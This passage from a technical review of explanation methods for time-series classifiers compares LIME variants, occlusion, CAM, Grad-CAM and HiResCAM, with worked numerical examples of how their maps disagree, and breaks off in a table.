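Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear model may not describe a strongly nonlinear classifier well, even near the original input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user. Publishing this measure with a time-series map would be useful, because the map looks the same whether the linear model explains 16% of the variation or all of it.

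Segments of unequal length cause another problem. For a linear score, a segment's coefficient is the sum of its steps' contributions. If a network averages the readings, and all readings are 1, a 40-step segment gets four times the coefficient of a 10-step segment. The map then shows each step in the long segment as four times as relevant, although all steps affect the score equally. Dividing each coefficient by the segment's length would fix this case.

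Several adaptations of LIME try to place the cuts better. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compares equal windows with five alternatives. Three use the matrix profile, which records how much each short stretch of the signal differs from its closest match elsewhere in the signal. "Slope" segmentation cuts where the profile changes most abruptly, and two "bin" versions group stretches with similar profile values. The fourth alternative, based on a technique called SAX, divides the readings into levels, such as low, medium and high, and starts a new segment whenever the level changes. The fifth uses windows that get longer towards the end of the signal. This makes some sense in forecasting, where the latest readings often matter most, but there is no general reason to do it in classification.

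Schlegel and colleagues tested TS-MULE on forecasting models, not classifiers. They replaced the readings it ranked most relevant, measured how much the forecast error grew, and divided this by the growth from replacing random readings. A score above 1 is therefore better than chance. Equal windows worked well on air-quality series of 24 steps, while slope cuts did better on traffic series of 72 steps. With a convolutional network on the traffic data, slope cuts scored 3.39 and the lengthening windows only 0.55. No way of cutting the series was best in every test, and they call the results preliminary.

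timeXplain, the framework by Mujkanovic and colleagues, keeps equal segments but changes other parts of the method. It replaces LIME's kernel with that of Kernel SHAP, a related method whose coefficients must add up to the difference between the score of the intact signal and that of the fully blanked one. If a pattern falls into three segments, each gets 1/3 instead of LIME's 1/4.

It can also switch frequency bands on and off instead of stretches of time. This would suit the hand-built network of Kechris and colleagues, where the evidence was a wave's frequency. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that blanking a spike also changes the signal's frequencies. If a classifier relies on frequencies, a map over time may therefore mark the spike even though the classifier doesn't look for spikes. A third option is to replace the signal's overall mean or standard deviation, for classifiers that rely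 on these.

One study used timeXplain to compare eight types of classifier on 33 datasets. For most pairs of classifiers, the median correlation between their maps over time was below 0.40, and the most similar pairs reached 0.56. Some disagreement is natural because these classifiers work in very different ways. But without the correlation between two runs on the same classifier, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from sampling noise.

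*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) changes three steps of LIME. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg describe the procedure as follows. To find the segments, LIMESegment slides a window along the signal and looks for the window elsewhere that correlates most strongly with it. If that is the next window along, the two go in the same segment. The method then adjusts the segments by comparing the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side of a boundary, until the signal has the number of segments the user asked for. To fill a segment, it finds a frequency that persists through the recording and uses that frequency as background.

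It also replaces the distance in the kernel with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two signals to line up their shapes before comparing them. Blanking a flat stretch then only slightly reduces the signal's closeness to the original, whereas the mask-based kernel reduces it by the same amount whichever segment is blanked. DIANNA, a library of explanation methods, also offers this distance.

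Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment did better than earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. It changes the segments, the fill and the weights together, so an overall improvement doesn't show which change helped. According to the Würzburg slides, the results depend heavily on the segmentation and the sampling, and the method has no theoretical analysis like the one for images.

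### Too few samples

A classifier normally gives the same score for the same input, so all the randomness in a LIME map comes from the choice of masks. If the score is exactly linear in the mask, any set with enough different masks gives the same coefficients. Otherwise, the linear model can only approximate the score, and each set of masks gives a slightly different approximation.

If the all-or-nothing detector's pattern falls into two of a signal's 20 segments, the correct coefficients are 0.5 for those two and 0 for the rest. With 1,000 masks and equal weights, each coefficient is typically off by about 0.016. With 100 masks, the error is about 0.06, which is still small enough to find the pattern. With 25 masks, there are only four more samples than unknowns (20 coefficients and a constant), so the fit becomes very unstable.

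The code for Captum's standard LIME class uses 25 masks by default, although the documentation lists the default as 50. Captum also treats each reading as its own segment by default. With these settings, LIME has to estimate 500 coefficients and a constant from only 25 scores for a 500-step signal. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit those scores perfectly, so the penalty determines which set becomes the map.

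Lasso normally gives non-zero coefficients to no more segments than there are samples. With 25 samples, at least 475 of the 500 steps will therefore get zero relevance, however many the network uses. Lasso can still find the right step if the score depends on only one, because hardly any other step will have been blanked in exactly the same samples. But if the score depends on dozens of steps, as one would expect for most networks, chance largely determines which few get non-zero coefficients. A ridge penalty would spread small values over all 500 steps.

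At this setting, the masks also add many artificial jumps to the signal. If each of 500 readings is randomly kept or set to zero, the signal switches between real readings and zeros about 250 times, compared with about ten times for 20 segments. A network with filters for sudden changes will respond mostly to these jumps.

Captum's documentation recommends grouping the readings into a small number of segments, but the code warns about the number only if it exceeds 10,000. The 500-step run would therefore finish without a warning and produce a map.

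Garreau and Mardaoui prove a guarantee in which the required number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of segments and rises steeply as the kernel gets narrower. At the default width, one factor in that number is $e^{64}$, which is more than $10^{27}$. Far fewer samples are needed in practice. In their tests on simple models, 1,000 samples already gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. The guarantee still shows that finer segments and a narrower kernel both make the map noisier unless the user adds samples.

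Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the same trade-off for time series. Too few segments give a coarse map that can mislead, while too many segments with too few samples give a noisy, overfitted one. Based on preliminary experiments, they chose one segment for every five steps, up to 30 segments, and 1,000 samples per fit. A 500-step signal therefore has 30 segments of 16 or 17 steps each. There is no general rule for choosing these numbers.

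The original LIME paper calls the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their similarity to the original input. That isn't convincing when each segment is kept in about half the samples, since most of the samples then have similar weights. A simple check is to run LIME again with a different random seed. If the most relevant segments differ between the two maps, the user needs more samples or fewer segments, and should get consistent LIME maps before comparing them with occlusion or Grad-CAM.

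### Samples unlike the training data

Occlusion blanks one window at a time, while LIME blanks about half the signal, so its samples are likely to be even further from the training data. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) tested whether LIME's samples and similar training examples could come from the same distribution, using text and photographs. For all 717 test documents, their statistical test distinguished the two sets once they contained 20 or more examples. It did the same for all 188 photographs with sets of 50.

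This is not surprising, because a half-blanked photograph is easy to tell from a real one. The classifier's outputs on the samples also differed from its outputs on real examples, for 72% of the documents with sets of 20 and for almost all with sets of 100. Some difference is necessary, because LIME can only work if the score changes when evidence is missing. The poor match between the surrogate models and the classifier's scores is more worrying. Rahnama and Boström judged it not much better than random, and found that in some cases it was worse when the samples were further from the training data.

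The study did not include signals, but partly blanked signals probably have the same problem. Ademi and Noppel (2026) see a fundamental limitation in filling a segment with, for example, its mean, because the resulting samples are out-of-distribution.

One response is to distort segments instead of replacing them. In *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier adaptation, LEFTIST, which fills segments with noise, straight lines or pieces of other recordings. They point out that random noise makes no sense as a country's electricity consumption. Their method stretches or compresses an interval in time, scales its values up or down, adds mild noise to it, or removes the rest of the series.

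This makes the samples more realistic but changes what the map means. If the method stretches intervals, the map highlights those where speed matters to the classifier, such as the part of a GunPoint recording where the hand rises, whereas if it scales them, the map highlights those where height matters. One classifier and signal can therefore have several correct maps, one for each kind of distortion. Stretching also changes the length of the series, which many classifiers can't handle without further processing.

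### Choosing among the variants

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 modified versions of LIME and sorts the problems they address into five groups: samples that don't represent the neighbourhood of the input, surrogates that don't match the classifier, explanations that are hard to read, unstable results, and long computing times. Twenty of the 48 are meant to make the results more stable, which suggests that the original method was less robust than its inventors thought.

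Six of the variants are for time series, including TS-MULE and LIMESegment. Three of the other four try to improve stability. One of these, Sig-LIME, replaces the linear model with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, so that the surrogate can represent combinations of segments. That could help when a pattern spans several segments, but a forest has no coefficient for each segment to put on a map, so it needs another measure of importance.

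It is hard to say which variant is best because there is no standard way to evaluate them, and many of the papers compared their version only with the original LIME. Knab and colleagues also found no available code for half of the variants. Readers who learn only that a study "used LIME" on a time series therefore know little about the map. They also need to know the segments, the fill, the kernel and the number of samples.

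## Grad-CAM: weighting the network's own feature maps

Unlike occlusion and LIME, Grad-CAM runs the classifier only once, on the intact signal, and builds its map from the feature maps inside the network. It requires no fill value or number of samples, and two runs give the same map. The user still has to choose a layer, and the network's design limits how precisely the map can locate a moment.

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied to GunPoint. CAM works only on some networks, but for those we can easily show exactly what the map means.

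### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for photographs. It requires a network that ends in global average pooling, where the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of averages. Sums give the same result in any order, so one can apply the weights first and average afterwards:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_m w_m^c\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_m(t) = b_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_c(t),\qquad M_c(t)=\sum_m w_m^c A_m(t)$$

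The curve $M_c(t)$ is the class activation map, and the logit is its average over time plus the constant. Here is a small case with two feature maps of four cells each, weights of 3 and −1, and a constant of −1:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class activation map | 0 | 12 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

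The logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The constant doesn't belong to any moment, so it can't appear on the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification.

The equation also shows that CAM is a kind of occlusion with a zero fill, except that it blanks cells of the last feature maps instead of readings in the signal. For example, setting both feature maps to zero at cell 2 would lower the logit by exactly 12/4 = 3. Unlike the values of an ordinary occlusion map, CAM's values can be added up, so blanking cells 2 and 3 together lowers the logit by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. But blanking a stretch of the signal can change many cells at once and create activity where there was none, so the two maps can differ.

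A class activation map explains a single logit, but softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If some stretch of an ECG adds 5 to the logit of every class, it is highlighted in every class's map but has no effect on the probabilities. To see why a network gave one class a higher score than another, it's better to subtract the second class's map from the first's.

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) brought CAM to time series with two networks that end in global average pooling. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) later applied it to a small network that uses body-tracking data to classify whether patients perform rehabilitation exercises correctly. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal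 Dependencies* (Mekonnen) describes an extension that averages the maps of all training examples in a class, which presumably works only if the patterns occur at about the same time in each recording.

Networks with other endings have to be rebuilt to use CAM. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several image networks with average pooling and retrained them. This raised VGGnet's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The equation also no longer holds if max pooling replaces average pooling, because max pooling passes on only the highest cell of each feature map. The formula for $M_c(t)$ would still give values to the other cells, although the logit doesn't depend on them.

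### From fixed weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by getting the weights from derivatives. The method first runs the signal through the network and stores the feature maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional one. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of those maps. Averaging the derivatives over time gives one weight per feature map, and the weighted maps are added together. Finally, a ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the software stretches the result to the length of the signal. With $T'$ cells in each feature map, the curve before stretching is

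$$L_c(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^c A_m(t)\Big),\qquad \alpha_m^c=\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_m(t)}$$

If the network ends in global average pooling, every cell of feature map $m$ has the same derivative, $w_m^c/T'$. The average derivative is therefore also $w_m^c/T'$, and the sum inside the ReLU is $M_c(t)/T'$. In the example above, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25 and the sum is (0, 3, −0.5, −0.5), which is the class activation map divided by four. Most software rescales the finished map to run from 0 to 1, which removes the factor of $1/T'$, so CAM and Grad-CAM then differ only in the ReLU.

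Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the logit, not the probability. For a network with a single logit, this choice makes no visible difference to the map, because the probability's derivatives are all $p(1-p)$ times the logit's, and rescaling removes this factor. With several classes, the derivative of a probability also contains the derivatives of the other classes' logits, so using the probability can change the map's shape.

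Grad-CAM weights the activity at each position in a hidden layer's feature maps and assumes that this position corresponds to the same position in the signal. The backward pass stops at that layer and never reaches the signal, so despite the "gradient" in its name, Grad-CAM doesn't measure how the logit would change if a reading were slightly higher or lower. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, note that gradients taken all the way back to the input look like white noise and in practice hardly differ between classes, which is a good reason to stop early. But because it stops early, Grad-CAM doesn't show which of the readings behind an active cell mattered.

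Grad-CAM also takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while occlusion can need hundreds of passes. Selvaraju and colleagues considered occlusion more trustworthy and used it as a reference. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was 0.254. They counted this in Grad-CAM's favour because CAM, on a network rebuilt for it, reached only 0.208. But 0.254 is still a weak correlation, so the paper that introduced Grad-CAM already showed that it disagrees with occlusion.

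### How precisely the map locates a moment

Many networks shorten the series by moving their filters several steps at a time or by pooling neighbouring cells. If the series becomes 16 times shorter overall, a signal of 500 steps leaves about 31 cells in each of the last feature maps. Grad-CAM computes one value per cell, so the software has to expand about 31 values to 500 to match the original signal.

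It usually does so by interpolation. Suppose three neighbouring cells have relevance 0, 8 and 0. Linear interpolation turns them into a ramp that climbs for 16 steps and falls for another 16. The steps halfway up and halfway down get a relevance of 4, which none of the cells had. On an ECG with 500 readings per second, the whole triangle lasts 64 milliseconds. The smooth curve looks like a precise measurement with a clear peak, but it is based on only one non-zero value. Repeating each cell's value 16 times would look uglier but would show the map's real resolution.

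Results on photographs suggest that this coarseness matters. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, an image network, so that its last feature maps had 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. The share of photographs in which the method failed to name and locate the object fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the altered network classified less accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects. The network missed the thin parts of bicycles, and they suspected that the 14 × 14 grid was the cause.

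A network without strides keeps one cell per time step, so it avoids interpolation. The standard network from Wang and colleagues, with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, has no strides. Each cell in its last layer depends on 14 readings, so the cells are not precise to one step, and a single odd reading can change 14 of them. *Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning* (2019) describes the layout of the companion ResNet, which stacks the same three layers three times. Each stack adds 13 readings, so a cell depends on 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 readings.

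When a network uses strides, its Grad-CAM map is blurrier than the distance between cells suggests. In the design that Arends and colleagues used, cells after twelve layers are at least 32 readings apart, but each depends on about 750 readings. Occlusion also blurs its maps, but the user can choose a narrower window, whereas a network's receptive field is fixed once the network is built.

Where a cell's mark lands within its receptive field depends on the padding. These are extra values, usually zeros, that a network adds at the ends of the signal so that the feature maps don't shrink. With equal padding at both ends, the cell sits near the middle of the readings it depends on. Some networks pad only at the start so that no cell depends on later readings, which puts the cell at the end of its receptive field and makes the whole map lag behind the signal. If the signal isn't near zero at its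 ends, padding with zeros can also create an artificial jump there, as a poorly chosen fill value can in occlusion.

In *XCM*, Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a network to avoid stretching the Grad-CAM map along the time axis. XCM pads its convolutions so that the feature maps stay as long as the signal. They compared it with an earlier network, MTEX-CNN, whose three strides of 2 reduce 100 steps to about 12 cells. They used 20 artificial series, each with 100 steps and two channels. Both channels were sine waves, but in half of the series the first channel contained a square signal from step 60 to step 80. Each network trained on ten series and classified the other ten without error.

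For one of the test series, Fauvel and colleagues marked all steps with a relevance above 0.6, then divided the number of marked steps that overlapped the square signal by the total number of steps covered by either. XCM's map over time was above 0.6 from step 63 to step 76 and scored 0.65. MTEX-CNN's map rose above the threshold only at step 68 and scored 0.4. A second MTEX-CNN map, which separates the channels, was too wide, covering steps 34 to 83, and scored 0.41.

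This fits the idea that stretching blurs the map, but the evidence is weak. The scores come from a single series and a single threshold, and Fauvel and colleagues admit that a higher threshold would have sharpened MTEX-CNN's maps. MTEX-CNN also has more than ten times as many weights as XCM and different final layers. One control does support the idea, because a version of XCM with full padding but with its layers in sequence, like those of MTEX-CNN, gave the same maps as XCM. Even so, the overlap measures only localisation. XCM's filters were 20 steps long, as long as the square signal, and the network could have relied on just one of the signal's edges.

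### When one weight per feature map is not enough

Averaging the derivatives does no harm if they are all equal, as they are with a pooling head. Some networks end in a dense layer instead, which has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Such a network can treat the same shape as evidence for a class early in the recording and against it later. Grad-CAM replaces each map's weights with their average, and Draelos and Carin showed that this can make it highlight places the network did not use.

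The problem appears even with two cells. Suppose the only feature map has values 3 and 1, and the dense layer weights them by −1 and 5.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight in the dense layer | −1 | 5 | |
| Contribution to the score | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight of 2) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| HiResCAM (cell by cell) | −3 | 5 | 2 |

The score is 2, and all the support for it comes from cell 2. Grad-CAM gives cell 1 three times as much relevance as cell 2, although cell 1 lowered the score. The average weight is positive, so the Grad-CAM map has the same shape as the feature map.

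Grad-CAM can also return a blank map for a confident decision. If the feature map is (1, 3) and the weights are −5 and 5, the score is −5 + 15 = 10. This network responds to activity that is stronger late in the recording than early on, but the weights average to zero, so Grad-CAM's map is zero everywhere.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

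$$H_c(t)=\sum_m \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_m(t)}\,A_m(t)$$

When a network ends in a single dense layer, the derivatives at the last convolutional layer are the dense layer's weights. Each cell of the HiResCAM map therefore shows what it contributed to the logit, and the cells sum to the logit minus its constant. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical up to scale for networks with a pooling head, such as those of Wang and colleagues, so switching to HiResCAM would change only the map's scale. The switch could change a lot for MTEX-CNN, which ends in dense layers. But with more than one dense layer, HiResCAM also loses the guarantee that its map shows each cell's contribution, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that could guarantee this for every network.

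They also measured the difference on photographs, using two networks with a single dense layer at the end. Across both networks and all 20 kinds of object, the average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, which follows from the proof. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had found lung disease by looking at the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

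People would probably not have noticed the error from the maps alone. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to paid volunteers, who judged Grad-CAM's maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Although Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful, they also overlapped slightly more with the objects on average (31.8% against 29.1% for one network, and 29.4% against 28.9% for the other). Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct.

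Anyone with access to the network can check for this problem. If the network has a pooling head, its Grad-CAM values before the ReLU and rescaling must add up to the logit minus its constant. If they don't, either the network has a different head or the software used the wrong layer.

### Evidence against the class

The final ReLU sets every negative value to zero. In the four-cell example, (0, 3, −0.5, −0.5) becomes (0, 3, 0, 0), so a reader can no longer distinguish cell 1, which had no effect on the logit, from cells 3 and 4, which lowered it. The values also no longer add up to the logit. Occlusion and LIME normally keep their signs, so a stretch that counts against the class can be visible on their maps but missing from Grad-CAM's.

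Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative areas in a photograph often belong to other objects. Without it, their localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good argument for using it to locate objects in photographs, but a much weaker one for a signal with two classes, where evidence against "faulty" is evidence for "healthy". If a network with a single logit classifies an engine as healthy, its map for "faulty" may be entirely blank, and then it can't show which parts of the signal supported that classification.

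The Grad-CAM paper also describes counterfactual explanations, which recover the negative part by reversing the sign of the derivatives before averaging, so that the ReLU keeps what it would otherwise remove. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Leaving out the ReLU and plotting the signed curve is simpler, and better for comparison with occlusion or LIME.

Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 also hides how strong each map originally was. A map whose highest value was 0.01 looks as strong as one whose highest value was 100, so readers can't compare colours between recordings, or between classes for the same recording.

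### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and an earlier one seems attractive for signals because it has more cells and smaller receptive fields. In the network with strides of 16, a layer after the first halving would still have 250 cells. Using the first layer helps less in the standard network without strides, where it only shrinks the receptive field from 14 readings to 8.

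The drawback of using an early layer is that its filters respond to simple shapes that occur throughout a recording. A filter in the first layer of an ECG network might respond to any steep rise, while later layers use that rise only if it belongs to a wide spike. Grad-CAM gives the filter one weight for the whole recording, so the map highlights every steep rise. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation in photographs got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. In a 200-layer network, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the network reduced the size of its feature maps.

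The match with CAM also holds only at the last convolutional layer. XCM ends in global average pooling, but Fauvel and colleagues took their maps from the first layer of each of its two branches, before further convolutions. They rate the faithfulness of these maps as perfect because, in earlier tests, randomising a network's weights or training labels changed its Grad-CAM maps. Those tests show that the maps depend on what the network has learned, but not that each highlighted step contributed to the score. The example with two cells shows that a step can be highlighted without contributing.

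### One curve for all channels

An ordinary convolutional network combines all channels in its first layer, so its feature maps have a time axis but no channel axis. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of this with motion data from badminton players. CAM marked one stretch of time for a smash and another for a clear (a high shot to the back of the court), but it marked all six channels alike, so nobody could tell which part of the movement distinguished the two shots. For an eight-lead ECG, Grad-CAM likewise gives one curve, while occlusion can blank each lead separately. Software that paints the curve over all eight leads makes them appear equally important.

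One remedy is to slide the filters along each channel separately, which gives a map for each channel. But the network then can't learn features that combine channels, such as simultaneous events in different channels. Boniol and colleagues found that its accuracy was 0.05 lower than the ordinary network's.

XCM has one branch of each kind and produces two maps, one for time and one for channels. In the test with the square signal, the channel map correctly marked the first channel, but it also showed high values at regular intervals on the second, which was the same sine wave in every series. Fauvel and colleagues dismiss these values because they repeat evenly along the channel. That is harder to do with a real recording, where the right answer isn't known in advance.

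Boniol and colleagues' own method, dCAM, trains a network on many arrangements of the same channels, with each row of the input containing all the channels in a different order. To explain a decision, the method shuffles the channels 100 times, computes a class activation map each time, and records how active the map is for each channel in each position. A channel matters at a given moment if the activity varies a lot with the channel's position, and is irrelevant if the activity stays the same. The final relevance is this variance multiplied by the average activity.

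The method produces a separate curve for each channel from a network that can still combine channels. By the paper's formulas, a pass with eight channels takes eight times as much computation as in an ordinary network, and each explanation needs 100 passes. The method also requires a specially built network, so it can't explain a classifier that is already in use. Because the map multiplies a variance by an average, it doesn't add up to the logit as CAM does.

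### Transformers

Transformers are networks that cut the input into pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens exchange information in every layer. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues name one of them, ConvTran, as the reference deep-learning model for classifying multichannel series. Tokens have no feature maps in the usual sense, but one can treat each position in a token's list as a feature map with one cell per token.

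If the network averages its tokens before the final layer, the CAM equation still holds. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), which classifies microscope slides from a sequence of image tiles, uses average pooling in both its convolutional network and its transformer mainly for this reason. The map correctly shows what each token contributed to the logit. But by the last layer, each token may contain information from the whole input, so a high value at one token doesn't prove that the evidence came from that part of the signal.

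Instead of averaging the tokens, many transformers add a class token, which represents no part of the input, and pass only that token to the final classification layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in image networks this can leave the Grad-CAM map almost blank when it is computed at the output of the last transformer layer. The logit doesn't depend on the other tokens there, so their derivatives are zero. Users get around this by choosing an earlier layer or by taking the weights from the class token's derivatives and applying them to the other tokens. They also have to decide which of several intermediate results within a layer to use as the feature maps.

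Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible maps for one standard transformer and one photograph. In their examples, some maps marked the dog in the picture, some marked the background, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog. They also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 58% cited only versions of the method designed for convolutional networks, and just 15% justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted it to transformers.

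The audit covers images only, but a transformer for signals involves the same choices of layer, token and intermediate result. *TextCAM* (2025) adds that the weights can be less stable in some transformers because the tokens mix. If a paper reports a Grad-CAM map for such a network without naming these choices, readers can't reproduce the map or tell whether someone picked it from a hundred others because it looked right.

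## One signal, three different maps: the causes worked through by hand

Two networks simple enough to calculate by hand show most of the reasons the three methods disagree. Neither example involves training or sampling noise, and each method follows its definition exactly, but the maps still differ in size, position and even sign.

### A pulse, and a network that adds up rises

The first network adds up every rise from one step to the next and ignores the falls:

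$$f(x)=\sum_{t=2}^{7}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-x_{t-1})$$

The signal is 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, which is a pulse at steps 3, 4 and 5. Its only rise is from step 2 to step 3, so the score is 2.

Grad-CAM uses the network's one feature map, which contains the rises 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. The score is the sum of these cells, so its derivative with respect to each cell is 1, and the average derivative is also 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, which leaves the map unchanged. The Grad-CAM map is therefore (2, 0, 0) over the three raised steps.

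Occlusion and LIME need the network's scores on blanked signals. With a zero fill, blanking a silent step changes nothing, so there are only eight different signals to score:

| Raised steps kept | Signal | Rises | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 0 2 2 2 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 0 0 2 2 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 0 2 0 2 0 0 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 0 2 2 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
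| 4 | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| none | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | none | 0 |

Occluding one step at a time uses the first four rows. Blanking step 3 or step 5 only shortens the pulse, so the score stays at 2 and the drop is 0. Blanking step 4 splits the pulse in two, which creates a second rise and lifts the score to 4, so the drop is 2 − 4 = −2. The map is (0, −2, 0). Blanking all three steps with a single window removes the pulse and lowers the score from 2 to 0, so each step gets a relevance of 2.

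LIME with single-step segments uses all eight rows. If they all have the same weight, each coefficient is the average score with the step on minus the average score with it off:

- Step 3: (2 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1
- Step 4: (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 − (4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2 − 2 = 0
- Step 5: (2 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

If the three steps form one segment, only the first and last rows remain, and the coefficient is 2 − 0 = 2. The next table adds occlusion with overlapping windows of two and three steps.

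| Method | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, width 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Occlusion, width 2, stride 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, width 3, stride 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion, one window over the pulse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LIME, single steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, the pulse as one segment | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Changing only the width of the occlusion window makes the middle of the pulse look harmful, then irrelevant, then helpful. With a width of 2, every window leaves at least one raised step in place, and one is enough for a rise of 2. With a width of 3, one of the three windows that cover each raised step removes the whole pulse, so the average drop is 2/3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect on a photograph, where the occlusion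 map concentrated on the main subject only when the grey patches were large.

The −2 comes from the fill. If we replace step 4 with a point on the straight line between its neighbours, the reading stays at 2 and the drop is 0. Replacing step 3 or step 5 in the same way also gives a drop of 0, so the width-1 map becomes blank.

A more principled fill doesn't help either. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the only fill consistent with the laws of probability is the average over all plausible contents, which Meng and colleagues approximated with a generative model. If every pulse in the data has the same height and lasts exactly three steps, the rest of the signal determines any single missing step. This fill would then restore the original reading, and every drop would be zero. A realistic fill removes the misleading −2, but a one-step window still can't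 reveal evidence duplicated in the other steps.

### Why the derivative and the drop differ

Ancona and colleagues give a formula that connects occlusion of single readings with gradients. With a zero fill, the drop equals the reading multiplied by the average derivative of the score as that one reading climbs from zero to its actual value:

$$f(x)-f(x_{[x_t=0]})=x_t\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\Big|_{x_t\to\alpha x_t}d\alpha$$

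As step 4 increases from 0 to 2, the second rise shrinks and the score falls from 4 to 2. The average derivative is −1, and multiplying it by the increase of 2 gives −2. As step 3 increases from 0 to 2, the rise into step 3 grows by as much as the rise from step 3 to step 4 shrinks. The score stays at 2, so the drop is 0.

Grad-CAM uses derivatives at the intact signal only, where the second rise doesn't exist. It has no way of registering what would happen if step 4 were missing. One might suspect that it disagrees with occlusion because it works on a hidden layer, but multiplying each reading by the score's derivative with respect to that reading also gives (2, 0, 0). (This assumes the usual software convention that a ReLU has a derivative of zero at zero.)

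### Two pulses, each enough for the decision

The second network detects pulses and adds up their strengths, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$z=6(a_1+a_2)-3,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both pulses have a strength of 1, and each occupies one cell of the network's feature map. Blanking a pulse sets its strength to zero.

| Pulses kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 |
| First only | 3 | 0.9526 |
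| Second only | 3 | 0.9526 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.0474 |

Removing one pulse lowers the logit from 9 to 3 but lowers the probability by only 0.047. Someone who runs occlusion on the probability might conclude that neither pulse matters much, although the probability falls by 0.952 when both are removed.

LIME gives a very different answer for the same probabilities. With equal weights, each pulse's coefficient is

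$$\frac{0.9999+0.9526}{2}-\frac{0.9526+0.0474}{2}=0.476$$

This is ten times the drop under occlusion, because half of LIME's masks have already removed the other pulse. On the logit, LIME and occlusion both give 6.

In Grad-CAM, the derivative is 6 in both cells. Each cell holds 1, so the map is (6, 6), or (1, 1) after rescaling. If we differentiate the probability instead, the derivative shrinks to 0.0007, but the rescaled map is still (1, 1).

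The effect gets worse as the evidence gets stronger. The next table extends the example to signals with one, two and three pulses:

| Relevance of each pulse | One pulse | Two pulses | Three pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, logit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
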